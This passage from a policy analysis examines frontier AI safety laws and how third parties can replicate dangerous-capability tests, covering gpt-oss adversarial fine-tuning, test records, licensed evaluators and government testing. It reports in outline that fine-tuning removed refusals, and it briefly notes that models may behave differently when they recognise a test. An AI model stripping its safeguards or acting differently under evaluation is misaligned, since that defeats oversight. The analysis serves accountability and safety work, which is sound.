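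All three filtering experiments used small models. Even the 6.9-billion-weight models took only about 1/4,000 of the computing needed to train a frontier model, so it isn't clear how the results carry over to frontier models. The suppression method worked better on larger models. But Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning to recover, relative to the computing used to train them.

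### OpenAI's test of a modified model

The study by Wallace and colleagues is the closest published example of the modification testing that SB 1047 would have required. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI staff tried to make it as dangerous as they could. They trained one version to stop refusing unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell to nearly zero with no loss of ability. They trained other versions further in hacking, or in biology with web browsing, and compared them with OpenAI's o3 and other companies' open-weight models.

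The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the rest. On four outside tests it was about level with o3, and on average 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese open-weight model. The hacking version barely improved, and without hints it solved none of the exercises that simulate an attack on a whole network. OpenAI had judged o3 below "High", the threshold at which a model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded the modified gpt-oss was also below that threshold.

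The comparison probably overstates how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to other open models, because the researchers didn't give those models the same extra training. The result for gpt-oss on its own is less certain. Wallace and colleagues concede that their training sets were small and their tools simple, and they didn't try to restore the material that OpenAI had filtered out.

That filtering doesn't seem to have achieved much. OpenAI had removed hazardous biology text and roughly halved several biology datasets, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar model whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced this way. This seems to conflict with the findings of *Deep Ignorance*. The most likely explanation is that halving a dataset still leaves plenty to learn from, but companies publish too little about their filters for anyone to be sure.

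In a court judging reasonable care, a developer could hardly argue that filtering was too expensive if it costs under 1 percent as much as training. But the developer also couldn't cite its filter as proof of care without testing whether the filter had worked on that particular model, including after modification. Few developers seem to run such tests. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release.

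### Would the duty ban open weights?

Opponents of SB 1047 argued that its rules on derivatives would amount to a ban on open-weight frontier models. Anyone can modify a downloaded model, and its built-in safeguards don't last. Even so, the bill would have made the original developer take reasonable care over modified copies, unless the modifier had spent more than $10 million. They said a company could never be confident it had done enough, so its lawyers would tell it not to publish the model.

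Supporters replied that the bill required only reasonable care, not certainty. Their FAQ, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, says a developer may publish a model if it runs safety tests and reasonably determines that the model lacks highly hazardous capabilities. Parts of the FAQ describe an earlier draft, but the final text works similarly. If a model can't do grave harm even with every safeguard removed, the duty is fairly easy to meet. OpenAI ran this kind of test on gpt-oss before publishing it, although no such law was in force.

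The shutdown duty in the final text did not require developers to be able to switch off downloaded copies, though some critics had feared it would.

Another reply is that the developer's release may not have caused the harm. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm that the release did not cause or materially enable. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* predicted that judges would ask whether the attacker could have done the same thing without the developer. If an equally capable open-weight model is already available, publishing another adds little risk, but small additions accumulate. If ten companies in turn each publish a model 3 points better at virology than the last, the score rises by 30 points and each company can say it hardly changed anything. Wallace and colleagues and Tse and colleagues both warn about this.

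The objection is much stronger for a model that would be dangerous without its safeguards and is clearly more capable than existing open ones. No known built-in safeguard would reliably withstand modification, so requiring reasonable care would nearly amount to a ban on publishing it. Supporters could accept this and say it was the point of the bill. The disagreement is then about how soon open-weight models will reach that level and what happens in doubtful cases.

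Open-weight models may now be reaching that level. OpenAI began treating one of its closed products as "High" for biology in July 2025, as a precaution. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models trail closed ones by six months to a year. By rough arithmetic, that would put open-weight models at a similar level between January and July 2026. In August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues, cited dual-use risks when it released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. Z.AI first let vetted security partners test the model, then gave more people access through its own service, and released the weights last.

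Staged release gives defenders time to prepare and developers a chance to change their minds, which weakens the claim that a model must be published either at once or never. But it can't make the safeguards last any longer once the weights are released.

The objection seems most persuasive in doubtful cases. Tse and colleagues note that risk estimates are more uncertain for open-weight models, and a cautious company would treat that uncertainty as a reason not to publish. The public would then lose the benefits of models that might have been harmless. For example, outside researchers can check a developer's claims about an open-weight model, and a hospital can run one without sending patient records to another company.

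*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restricting open weights is misdirected because fine-tuning services have the same weakness. They do, but a company running such a service can still watch for misuse and withdraw the model. The shared weakness is a better reason to regulate fine-tuning services as well, which SB 1047 would have done.

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act avoid the dispute by imposing no duty of care over derivatives. Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act would cover modified versions of a model. They would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts together with them, but not anyone else who has already downloaded a copy. An order would therefore be fully effective only if officials issued it before the developer released the weights. But the U.S. House of Representatives text allows a developer to publish its report and the weights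 at the same time, so officials could learn of the danger too late to contain it unless a private evaluator had warned them earlier.

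## What it takes for a third party to repeat a safety test

Outsiders have to take a developer's published safety score on trust unless they can run the test themselves. SB 1047 and the RAISE Act as passed would have required developers to record their tests in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". Neither text specifies how much detail is sufficient or what an outsider should be able to do with it.

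### Repeating a procedure, a result or a conclusion

"Replicating" a test can mean following the same procedure, getting the same result or reaching the same conclusion about the danger. In the invented virology test, a model scored 58 percent against a threshold of 40. An outsider who followed the same steps and got 54 percent would reach the same conclusion, because both scores are above the threshold. If the developer had got 39 percent and the outsider 41, they would have reached opposite conclusions from almost identical results. They could also both get 58 percent and disagree about the danger, if the outsider thinks that answering questions about a failed experiment reveals little about whether someone could carry out an experiment.

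The clause, as the California Legislature worded it, covers only the procedure. The developer also had to record its results, but nobody else had to get the same ones. A different score from an outsider would therefore not have shown that the developer had broken this duty. The developer would have broken it by recording too little detail for anyone to run the test, even if its own score was accurate.

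This seems the right choice, because a law that demanded identical results would put almost every developer in breach. *Best Practice* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, points out that a model's answers vary even at the setting meant to remove randomness, partly because of how the provider's computers batch requests together. The network consists of government AI bodies from nine countries and the European Union.

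California's clause left a gap because it applied to the tests "used in the assessment" of whether the model could cause grave harm. Suppose a developer tries twenty versions of the instructions and bases its assessment on the one that produced the lowest score. Read narrowly, the clause required a record of that version only, and an outsider could repeat the test faithfully and get the same misleading score. The International Network advises evaluators to record which settings they tried and discarded, and why, so that others can judge whether the final test was fair. A court might have read "sufficient detail" to require such a record, but that isn't obvious.

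Developers also only had to make the record "as and when reasonably possible". That presumably allows for delays and for things that are hard to write down, such as an expert's improvised questions, though a careless company might use it to excuse missing pages. "Third parties" most naturally means competent evaluators with suitable equipment. A developer could check its own record by giving it to such an evaluator, who has never spoken to the testing team, and counting the questions they ask.

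### A complete record of one test

The table shows a record of the virology test, with invented details. Its headings mostly follow the International Network's guidance and *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests drawn up with advice from 23 experts.

| Item | What the developer writes down | What an outsider cannot do without it |
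|---|---|---|
| Question and threshold | Does the model beat the average practising virologist at troubleshooting? Threshold of 40 percent, set on 1 March, before testing | Tell whether the developer picked the threshold after seeing the score |
| Model version | Final weights of 3 March, with a digital fingerprint of the file; run on company computers without compression | Confirm that it is the same model |
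| Safeguards | Filters off, refusal training left in; the model refused 40 times in 2,000 answers, scored as wrong | Tell a model that doesn't know from one that won't answer |
| Prompts | Full text of the instructions, which staff refined on 40 separate practice questions | Put the questions in the same way |
| Tools | Live web search, 4 to 6 March, with a copy of every page the model opened | Give the model the same information |
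| Attempts and settings | Ten answers per question, high reasoning effort, standard randomness | Give the model the same number of chances |
| Computing budget | Up to 50,000 tokens per answer | Know when to cut the model off |
| Tasks | All 200 short-answer questions, version 1.2, with the answer key and its authors' qualifications | Ask the same questions |
| Scoring rule | A question counts as right if at least one of its ten answers is right; a named AI model marks them, following the attached instructions | Turn the same answers into the same score |
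| Human comparison | 30 practising virologists, one answer per question, web search allowed; average 40 percent | Check where the threshold came from |
| Uncertainty | 116 of 200 right, or 58 percent; 95 percent interval of 51 to 65; two more full runs gave 57 and 60 | Judge whether a different score is surprising |

The developer should also keep the code and all 2,000 answers with their marks. The International Network recommends keeping full logs of both the tested model and the marking model, because an average score alone is not enough. At up to 50,000 tokens each, the answers total at most 100 million tokens, or about 400 megabytes of text, which is easy to store. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, running the test again would cost no more than $1,000, plus the searches. For a test like this one, the outsider's main problem is knowing exactly what to run, rather than paying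 for the computing.

Some of these items can decide the outcome by themselves. Suppose 720 of the 2,000 answers were right. Under the rule in the table, the model scores 58 percent, which is above the threshold. If the outsider instead averages over all the answers, the score is 36 percent, which is below it. The format of the questions matters too. If they had been multiple choice with four options, a model that guessed at random would get at least one of its ten answers to a question right 94 percent of the time.

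The marking model needs its own entry because it makes mistakes, and this scoring rule magnifies them. If it accepts 1 percent of wrong answers, a question with ten wrong answers has almost a 10 percent chance of counting as right. Across 84 questions that the tested model can't answer, about eight would be counted as right, which adds 4 percentage points to the score. The choice of marking model also matters. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that marking models recognise models from their own family and score them more generously. They want developers to report whether the marking model was checked against human experts, and how often the two agreed.

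The entry on safeguards addresses another source of misleading scores. A developer that tests only with refusals and filters switched on may get a low score from a model that would be dangerous once someone bypassed them. McCaslin and colleagues say developers should ideally test both with and without safeguards. If the developer tested an earlier version of the model than the one it released, they also ask for an estimate of how much the two differ in ability.

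Tests that use live web search are hard to repeat because the web changes. One solution is to have the model search a fixed collection of documents instead. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic made one of its evaluations reproducible this way, using about 100,000 web documents checked by people. A real attacker would have the whole web, so such a test may underestimate how much the model could help them.

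The uncertainty entry needs more than one number. The interval of 51 to 65 percent reflects the choice of questions. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's innovation department, explains such an interval as the range to expect from a different set of similar questions. An outsider who reuses the same 200 questions should usually get much closer to 58 percent. Suppose the model always gets 100 of them right, always gets 68 wrong, and has an even chance on each of the other 32. Repeat runs would then mostly fall within about 3 points of 58 percent, compared with 7 points for new questions. A score of 52 percent would therefore be unusual on the same questions, though not on new ones, and the outsider can tell only if the record includes repeated runs. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal measurement agency, published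 a statistical method for this kind of problem in February 2026. NIST tested the method on 22 frontier models and found that in many cases it measured the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

Question-and-answer tests are relatively easy to repeat, but the clause would also have covered tests that depend on people, such as having an outside team spend 300 hours trying to get past a model's safeguards. The developer can record the team's qualifications, instructions, tools and hours, but not its ingenuity, so a second team could follow the same instructions and find a weakness that the first one missed. Uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with the model than with, say, an ordinary internet search, have the same problem. Repeating either kind of test means recruiting similar people and giving them the same conditions, so the record has to explain how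 the developer found the first group.

### Keeping the record without publishing it

Publishing the whole record would often be a bad idea. A test of whether a model can help make a weapon may contain correct answers about how to make one. A description of how testers got past the safeguards would be what ISED calls a "step-by-step adversarial playbook".

Even harmless questions can lose their value once they are online, because they may end up in the training data of later models, which can then score well from memory. Developers can also use published questions to generate similar ones for training, so ISED thinks only withholding a large proportion of a test substantially reduces the risk. A model whose weights are already final can't learn the questions this way, but it might look up the answers if the test allows web search.

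The clause avoids most of this because developers had to publish the protocol but only had to keep the record. Replication is therefore still possible when the record is secret, as long as someone trustworthy can read it in confidence. Everyone else then has to rely on that reader.

To make this reliance a little more comfortable, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a developer that leaves sensitive details out of a public report give them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that body's statement about them in the report. ISED recommends describing how the evaluators made and validated the questions, perhaps with artificial examples. An outsider could use that description to write new questions, which would test the developer's conclusion quite well but would not repeat the original procedure.

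Vishwarupe and colleagues go further and propose that the strength of a safety claim depend on how much others can check. They address the proposal to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, rather than to lawmakers. Researchers would publish their test materials if that is safe, and could then make the claim at full strength. If it isn't safe, a confidential panel would examine the materials and publish a statement on whether they support the claim. If confidential review isn't feasible either, researchers could mention the result as background but not use it to argue that a model is below a threshold or fit for release.

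In an invented example, a company claims that its model stays below a danger threshold on 2,400 prompts about weapons. The company gives a review panel the prompts, the marking instructions, the score for each prompt, the reasons for the threshold, instructions for access and a fingerprint of the model's weights. The panel finds the claim adequately supported, with three reservations. The marking model disagreed with the majority of human markers on about 8 percent of a sample, and the company hadn't allowed for this when comparing the score with the threshold. The company also hadn't tested the model as an agent, meaning a system that uses tools and works through a task in steps, or checked whether the model behaved differently because it recognised a test.

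A developer could satisfy the replication clause and still have all three of these problems, because none of them prevents someone from repeating the procedure. The example also shows that a full record lets outsiders find weaknesses before they run any tests.

One objection to confidential review is that few people are qualified to do it, and many of them have ties to the companies. Another is that the materials could leak. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose fixed terms for panel members, recusal from cases involving recent collaborators, and a log of who opened which file. They estimate that each paper would take 40 to 60 hours of panel time, which is manageable for the handful of papers in their pilot. The conflict-of-interest rules seem workable. Leaks are the harder problem because nobody can take back a leaked recipe for a pathogen, so a developer could reasonably insist that reviewers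 work on its premises.

The last tier, material that may be too sensitive even for confidential review, is the most contentious. Their example is a live test of whether a model can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under their rule, a company that ran such a test and showed it to nobody could not cite it as evidence that its model is safe to release. The rule is severe, but the alternative is to accept the most important claims on the least evidence. SB 1047 had no such rule, although a court judging reasonable care could have considered the "quality and rigor" of the developer's documentation.

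Governments keep their tests secret too. On 3 August 2026 the White House announced that it had finalised a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models, but it had not disclosed the document or the metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). In July NIST started a separate testing programme that withholds its questions from models until they are tested, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. This protects the questions, but a developer that disputes its score can't simply rerun the test.

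### Why the record needs the model

Even a perfect record is of little use to someone who can't run the same model. Ordinary customers can use only the released version, with its filters on, but the test in the table ran with them off. A customer who asked all 200 questions might get mostly refusals. McCaslin and colleagues concede that even a very detailed report may not make every result replicable, because the test may have used a private version of the model or private software around it. An outsider needs access to the tested version, and the clause itself gave nobody a right to it.

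Open weights solve only part of this problem. The same published model can have materially different abilities when two companies run it, for example because one has compressed the weights to save money. The International Network advises evaluators to try a few questions first, compare the results with the developer's published scores and investigate any large gap. This is a good way to catch a faulty setup, but it is risky in a re-test, because an evaluator who keeps adjusting the setup until the results match the developer's scores is no longer checking those scores.

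The record may also outlast the model. The five-year retention rule covered neither the weights nor the marking model, which may be another company's product. Once either was gone, an outsider could still read the record and look for mistakes, but could not run the test. The risk of theft is a better argument against keeping old weights than the storage they need. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

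### What developers disclose today

Public reports on frontier models contain much less than the record in the table. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, companies usually report how often a model refuses harmful requests but withhold the requests and the markers' instructions. They also say that when outside experts have tried to misuse a model, companies almost never publish the procedure or the reasons for the threshold. The paper calls this pattern, in which claims are harder to check when more depends on them, an "evidential inversion". It cites the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which companies averaged 40 points out of 100 and no major developer adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions.

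That index covers transparency in general, and the paper's reproducibility ratings, which range from "high" for ordinary image-recognition research to "near zero" for overall safety conclusions, are the researchers' own judgements. But the paper's main example is strong because it involves a relatively open company. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it published a technical report and a risk assessment, and the UK's AI Security Institute published an independent evaluation. Key parts of the risk assessment were still redacted, and outsiders could not reproduce the results that the safety claims relied on.

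Developers disclose some of the items in the table. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), from a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compares what eight developers reported about how they drew out their models' full ability. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported flexible token limits in its hacking tests and gave results for five attempts in some of its weapons-related tests. An outsider could use this to learn something about the attempts and the computing budget, but would still need the prompts, tasks and marking instructions to repeat the tests.

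Naming a public test isn't always enough either. For its o3 model, OpenAI used a published test of laboratory protocols but changed the questions from multiple choice to open-ended to make them harder and more realistic. The change was sensible, and OpenAI mentioned it, but as McCaslin and colleagues note, third parties can't follow such changes unless the developer documents them well. Someone who downloaded the original would run a different and probably easier test.

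All this evidence comes from published documents and doesn't cover the private records that the clause concerned. A company that publishes a single percentage may well have kept every prompt and answer, since its engineers would probably want them for their own work. Outsiders can't tell whether it has, and it's not clear how many companies check internally. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve company frameworks and gave seven of them no points for involving internal auditors.

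### The European code and American guidance

The European Union has kept something close to the duty that California and New York dropped. Developers can sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the International Network, an appendix to the code's safety chapter requires signatories to demonstrate that their model evaluations are reproducible, internally valid (roughly, that the result isn't caused by a faulty test) and externally valid (that it holds outside the test). Reproducibility usually means that a second run gives a consistent result, so the code appears to require more than a repeatable procedure.

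The code also addresses weak tests. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, signatories must use at least state-of-the-art methods to bring out a model's abilities, and must match what likely misusers could do. A developer that allowed one attempt per question and recorded it carefully would satisfy the American clause but could fail this requirement. SB 1047 covered weak tests under its separate duty of reasonable care.

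Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must keep their safety records for at least ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Signing is voluntary, and a company can show compliance with the EU AI Act in other ways. Since 2 August 2026, however, the European Commission has been able to demand information and access to models. A developer that has signed the code and sells the same model in California may therefore already keep, for the Commission, most of the record that SB 1047 would have required.

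American guidance is voluntary and still mostly in draft. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* asked for comments on a draft guide and said that consistent practices for reproducibility were "only beginning to emerge". The International Network built on that draft in July with more specific instructions. It says evaluators should record the model version, the company running it, the exact code version and all settings, because the logs may otherwise be impossible to interpret or reproduce later. NIST is also drafting lists of what developers should document about models and datasets, and it intends to submit these lists to standards bodies.

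This guidance is most detailed for the tests that are easiest to repeat. The International Network's document covers automatically scored tests but leaves out attempts to break safeguards, tests of agents and uplift studies, which often matter more for judging catastrophic risk. NIST has started on guidance for uplift studies with *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a request for comments on another draft, published on 24 November.

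SB 1047 would have given such documents some legal force by requiring developers to consider applicable NIST guidance when meeting their duties. A company that left out half the items on a NIST list would have struggled to argue that its record was detailed enough. New York's 2025 act did not refer to NIST, so its courts would have had to work out the standard with less help.

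## Who repeats the test and with what access

A complete test record is useful only to someone who is allowed to read it and run the model. Developers mostly decide who gets that access in California now, and will in New York from January. Several other laws and proposals would bring in someone else, but they differ on who picks the tester, who pays, what the tester can see and who reads the result. An evaluator chosen by the developer is much less of a threat to a flattering score than one that can demand the model's weights.

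### The FRONTIER Act's licensed evaluators

The federal FRONTIER Act describes its outside evaluators in the most detail. It would require a yearly audit of every large developer, meaning one with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past three years. The auditor would need no licence and would report whether the company has "substantially complied" with its own framework.

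Very large developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period, would also have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private evaluator licensed by the government. The IVO judges whether the company's safeguards are good enough, not just whether it follows its own rules. The U.S. House of Representatives text defines good enough as making the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The process would work like this:

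1. An applicant for a licence submits a plan with the benchmarks and methods it would use, how it would keep them current and who would do the work. The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate.
2. The developer hires a licensed IVO for continuous assessment, which includes models that the company uses only internally.
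3. The developer gives the IVO, on request, unredacted records and access to staff, systems and anything else reasonably necessary. It may impose security rules, but only narrow ones, and the IVO must report any material limit on what it could see.
4. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the company has no formal chance to soften it first.
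5. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do about the recommendations, and the IVO has another seven to say whether that is enough. By day 30 the developer must send the Under Secretary its own report, with the IVO's opinion, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the assessment.

If, between reports, an IVO decides that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it must report that within seven days. It must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

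None of this obliges the IVO to rerun the developer's tests. It could read logs and interview staff instead, if its approved plan provided for that. The closest provision to a right to retest is the Under Secretary's power to order an extra assessment at any time, for instance to "reproduce or validate assessment findings". The bill defines an assessment as a review by an IVO, so read literally, this power covers reproducing the IVO's findings but not the developer's own scores. The distinction may matter little in practice, because an IVO's findings would often rest on those scores.

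Who repeats the assessment matters more. The Under Secretary may tell the developer to obtain the extra assessment, and the developer could presumably return to the IVO that made the original finding. But the Under Secretary may instead order "a licensed IVO" to do it, which seems to allow picking a different one. A second IVO would have material to work from, because the first must describe its methods and keep its supporting materials for five years. This requirement is the closest the bill comes to SB 1047's test record, though it covers the evaluator's work rather than the developer's.

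An IVO can lose its licence for a misleading plan, for seriously departing from the plan, for losing its independence or for using obsolete methods. It can also lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't make. Victims of a disaster could sue an IVO only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, so a careless IVO would mainly risk losing its licence. An IVO is probably safest if it recommends a fix for every problem it notices. The bill doesn't oblige the developer to make those fixes, although the Under Secretary's rules could in some circumstances.

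The first report could take about two years from enactment, plus the time needed to review licence applications. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, developers would have a year from the first licence to hire an IVO, and the report could take another six months.

### Choosing and paying a private evaluator

Suppose three evaluators, Alder, Birch and Cedar, offer to repeat the invented virology test from the earlier sections, which has a threshold of 40 percent. Alder and Birch would give the model ten attempts per question, and it would score 58 percent. Cedar would give it one attempt, and it would score 35 percent. A developer free to choose its evaluator will be tempted to hire Cedar, because that score is below the threshold. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could refuse Cedar a licence because its plan is inadequate, but this works only if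 officials read the plans closely enough to notice the number of attempts.

Even a good evaluator may worry about losing a client, because only a handful of companies are likely to count as very large developers and each could provide much of an IVO's income. For the yearly audit, the bill bans financial interests between the company and its auditor, as well as fees that depend on the result. For IVOs, it leaves such matters to the Under Secretary's rules, which must cover conflicts of interest and require IVOs to report their funding. A flat fee doesn't remove the problem, because the company can hire someone else next time.

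The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, defends the private market because it could attract people a government office might struggle to hire, such as former AI company engineers and insurance veterans. The foundation traces the idea to "regulatory markets", a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark in which government sets the goals and licensed private bodies work out how to meet them. The argument about talent is a good one, but an engineer who left a company last year may still own its shares or hope to return, and the bill doesn't say how long such a person must wait before assessing a former employer.

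Illinois's SB 315, which requires outside audits, was awaiting signature when the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared it with the June 2026 discussion draft of the federal bill. By August, the advocacy group ARI (2026) counted three states with frontier safety statutes, so Illinois had almost certainly joined California and New York. The Illinois audit requirement may not last long if Congress acts, because the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office lists SB 315 among the state laws that the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause is aimed at. The first federal audits would not be due until a year after enactment, which could leave a gap if the Illinois requirement lapsed immediately.

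Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026, would do less to control evaluators. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and that developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, as under the FRONTIER Act. But *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) points out that they could certify themselves, and that Commerce could never set standards for them. In the invented example, nobody could stop Cedar from registering. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

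This is odd, because Anthropic had described the same problem well four months earlier. Its June policy framework (Anthropic, 2026) warned of "evaluator shopping" and suggested that agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers in high-stakes cases. It also suggested a common industry fund to pay evaluators, cooling-off periods for staff who move between evaluators and developers, and exploring a licensing system. Random assignment among Alder, Birch and Cedar would still assign Cedar to the developer one time in three, so it works best when combined with licensing.

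In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who said the draft put the framework into legislative language without including everything the company wanted. Cimino said the company would revise it to clarify that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators. One strict state might be enough to set the standard nationally, since developers sell across the country and may not want a separate evaluator for each state. But Mowshowitz notes that the evaluator a company picks would probably be the government's only source of information from inside that company. If so, a weak evaluator would leave officials with little evidence of their own, and the states' standards would have to be in place before the federal law relied on them.

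The framework would give evaluators more freedom to publish than the FRONTIER Act does. They would see the unredacted risk report and use the developer's most capable models. They could then publish their own review, including any disagreement with the company's conclusions, with few restrictions beyond keeping confidential details secret. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer redacts and publishes the IVO's report, although federal and state officials can ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction that seems too broad.

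### Government testers

A government agency doesn't depend on a developer for business, so it has no commercial reason to test the developer's model leniently. However, it has trouble getting access to the model.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409) makes government access to unreleased models voluntary. President Trump signed it on 2 June 2026. A developer can ask the government whether an unreleased model counts as a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified benchmark of hacking ability. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing.

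Thirty days is enough to repeat many automated tests but tight for tests that depend on people. Three testers working 40 hours a week would need two and a half weeks for a 300-hour attempt to break a model's safeguards, leaving the developer about 12 days to fix what they find and have them try again. The benchmark covers only hacking, so nobody would repeat the virology test under this order. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to see how officials reached its score.

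The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. Earlier agreements gave NIST access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release, but did not cover every frontier company or make the testing public.

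It isn't clear how voluntary the new scheme is in practice. The Congressional Research Service says the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. According to ARI, by August officials were regularly blocking releases on criteria they did not specify. If that's right, a company can refuse the review but may then be unable to release its model. Officials would have plenty of leverage to obtain access, but outsiders would still have no test they could repeat.

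The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), or S. 2938, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed the bill in September 2025. Developers would have to take part and hand over, on request, any materials the programme needs, which may include code, training data and weights. With the weights, the department could run the exact version in the developer's record, switch off its filters and fine-tune it to see what an attacker could make it do. The bill also calls for testers as skilled as sophisticated attackers and, where feasible, for blind evaluations and independent outside assessments.

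However, the bill bans release by developers that refuse to take part but sets no pass mark, so a developer that takes part could still release a model that does terribly. The department would give the developer a formal report on the risks, and would send Congress a detailed proposal for permanent oversight within 360 days. So the programme looks more like a way to collect evidence than a test that models must pass, at least at first. It would also gather valuable material in one place. The Congressional Research Service warned that even the executive order could make federal systems a target by concentrating sensitive model details there, and a store of model weights would be a far more tempting target.

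Article 92 of the EU's AI Act gives the Commission the power to demand access to a general-purpose model. Its AI Office can evaluate the model if the developer's documents are not enough to establish compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can request access through an API, the connection that customers' software uses, or by other technical means, including the source code. It can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Before requesting access, the office may question the developer about its internal testing, which would help identify the tests to repeat. To repeat the virology test, which ran with the filters off, the Commission would have to request more than ordinary API access.

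The newest American proposal is less specific. On 19 November 2026 Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, two Democrats and a Republican, released an outline of a Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of AI Act. According to the announcement from Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the bill would require safety frameworks, provide for government oversight and let states go further. Maloy says in the announcement that the bill brings in "an outside set of eyes", but the announcement doesn't specify who the outsiders would be or what they could examine. The sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the text.

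The table compares the arrangements that are specific enough.

| Tester | Who picks it | Who pays | Access | Who gets the full result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IVO under the FRONTIER Act | Developer, from those with licences | Developer | Unredacted records, staff and systems | Commerce and the developer |
| Yearly auditor under the FRONTIER Act | Developer | Developer | Similar, but the developer may forbid notes and copies | Commerce and the developer |
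| Evaluator in Anthropic's June framework | Developer, or random assignment in some cases | Ideally government or a common fund | Unredacted reports and the most capable models | The public, apart from confidential details |
| Agencies under Executive Order 14409 | Government | Government | Voluntary, for up to 30 days | Government, and the developer "as appropriate" |
| Energy Department under S. 2938 | Government | Government | Code, data and weights on request | The department and the developer |
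| AI Office under the EU's AI Act | Commission | Commission | API or other means, including source code | Commission |

The Energy Department, the tester with the strongest access, would do much of its work in secret. That protects dangerous details, but if a developer announced a score of 35 percent and the department privately measured 58 percent, outsiders would know only the developer's score unless the government chose to disclose its own.

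### Setting the standard and judging by it

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to the executive order because the NSA's director helps set the hacking standard and then decides which models meet it. Without outside experts to check the work, a mistake could easily go unnoticed.

A classified benchmark might contain 50 hacking exercises and class a model as "covered" if it solves 30. If eight of the exercises have a bug that accepts any answer, a model that solves only 24 of the others would score 32 and be covered. The developer couldn't point out the bug because it would never have seen the exercises, and the agency that wrote them would have no particular reason to look for it.

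Defenders of the order could reply that such a mistake does little harm, because the designation leads only to a request for access, which the developer may refuse, and the director must consult other officials first. This argument is fairly convincing based on the text of the order, but much less so if the same officials are also delaying releases.

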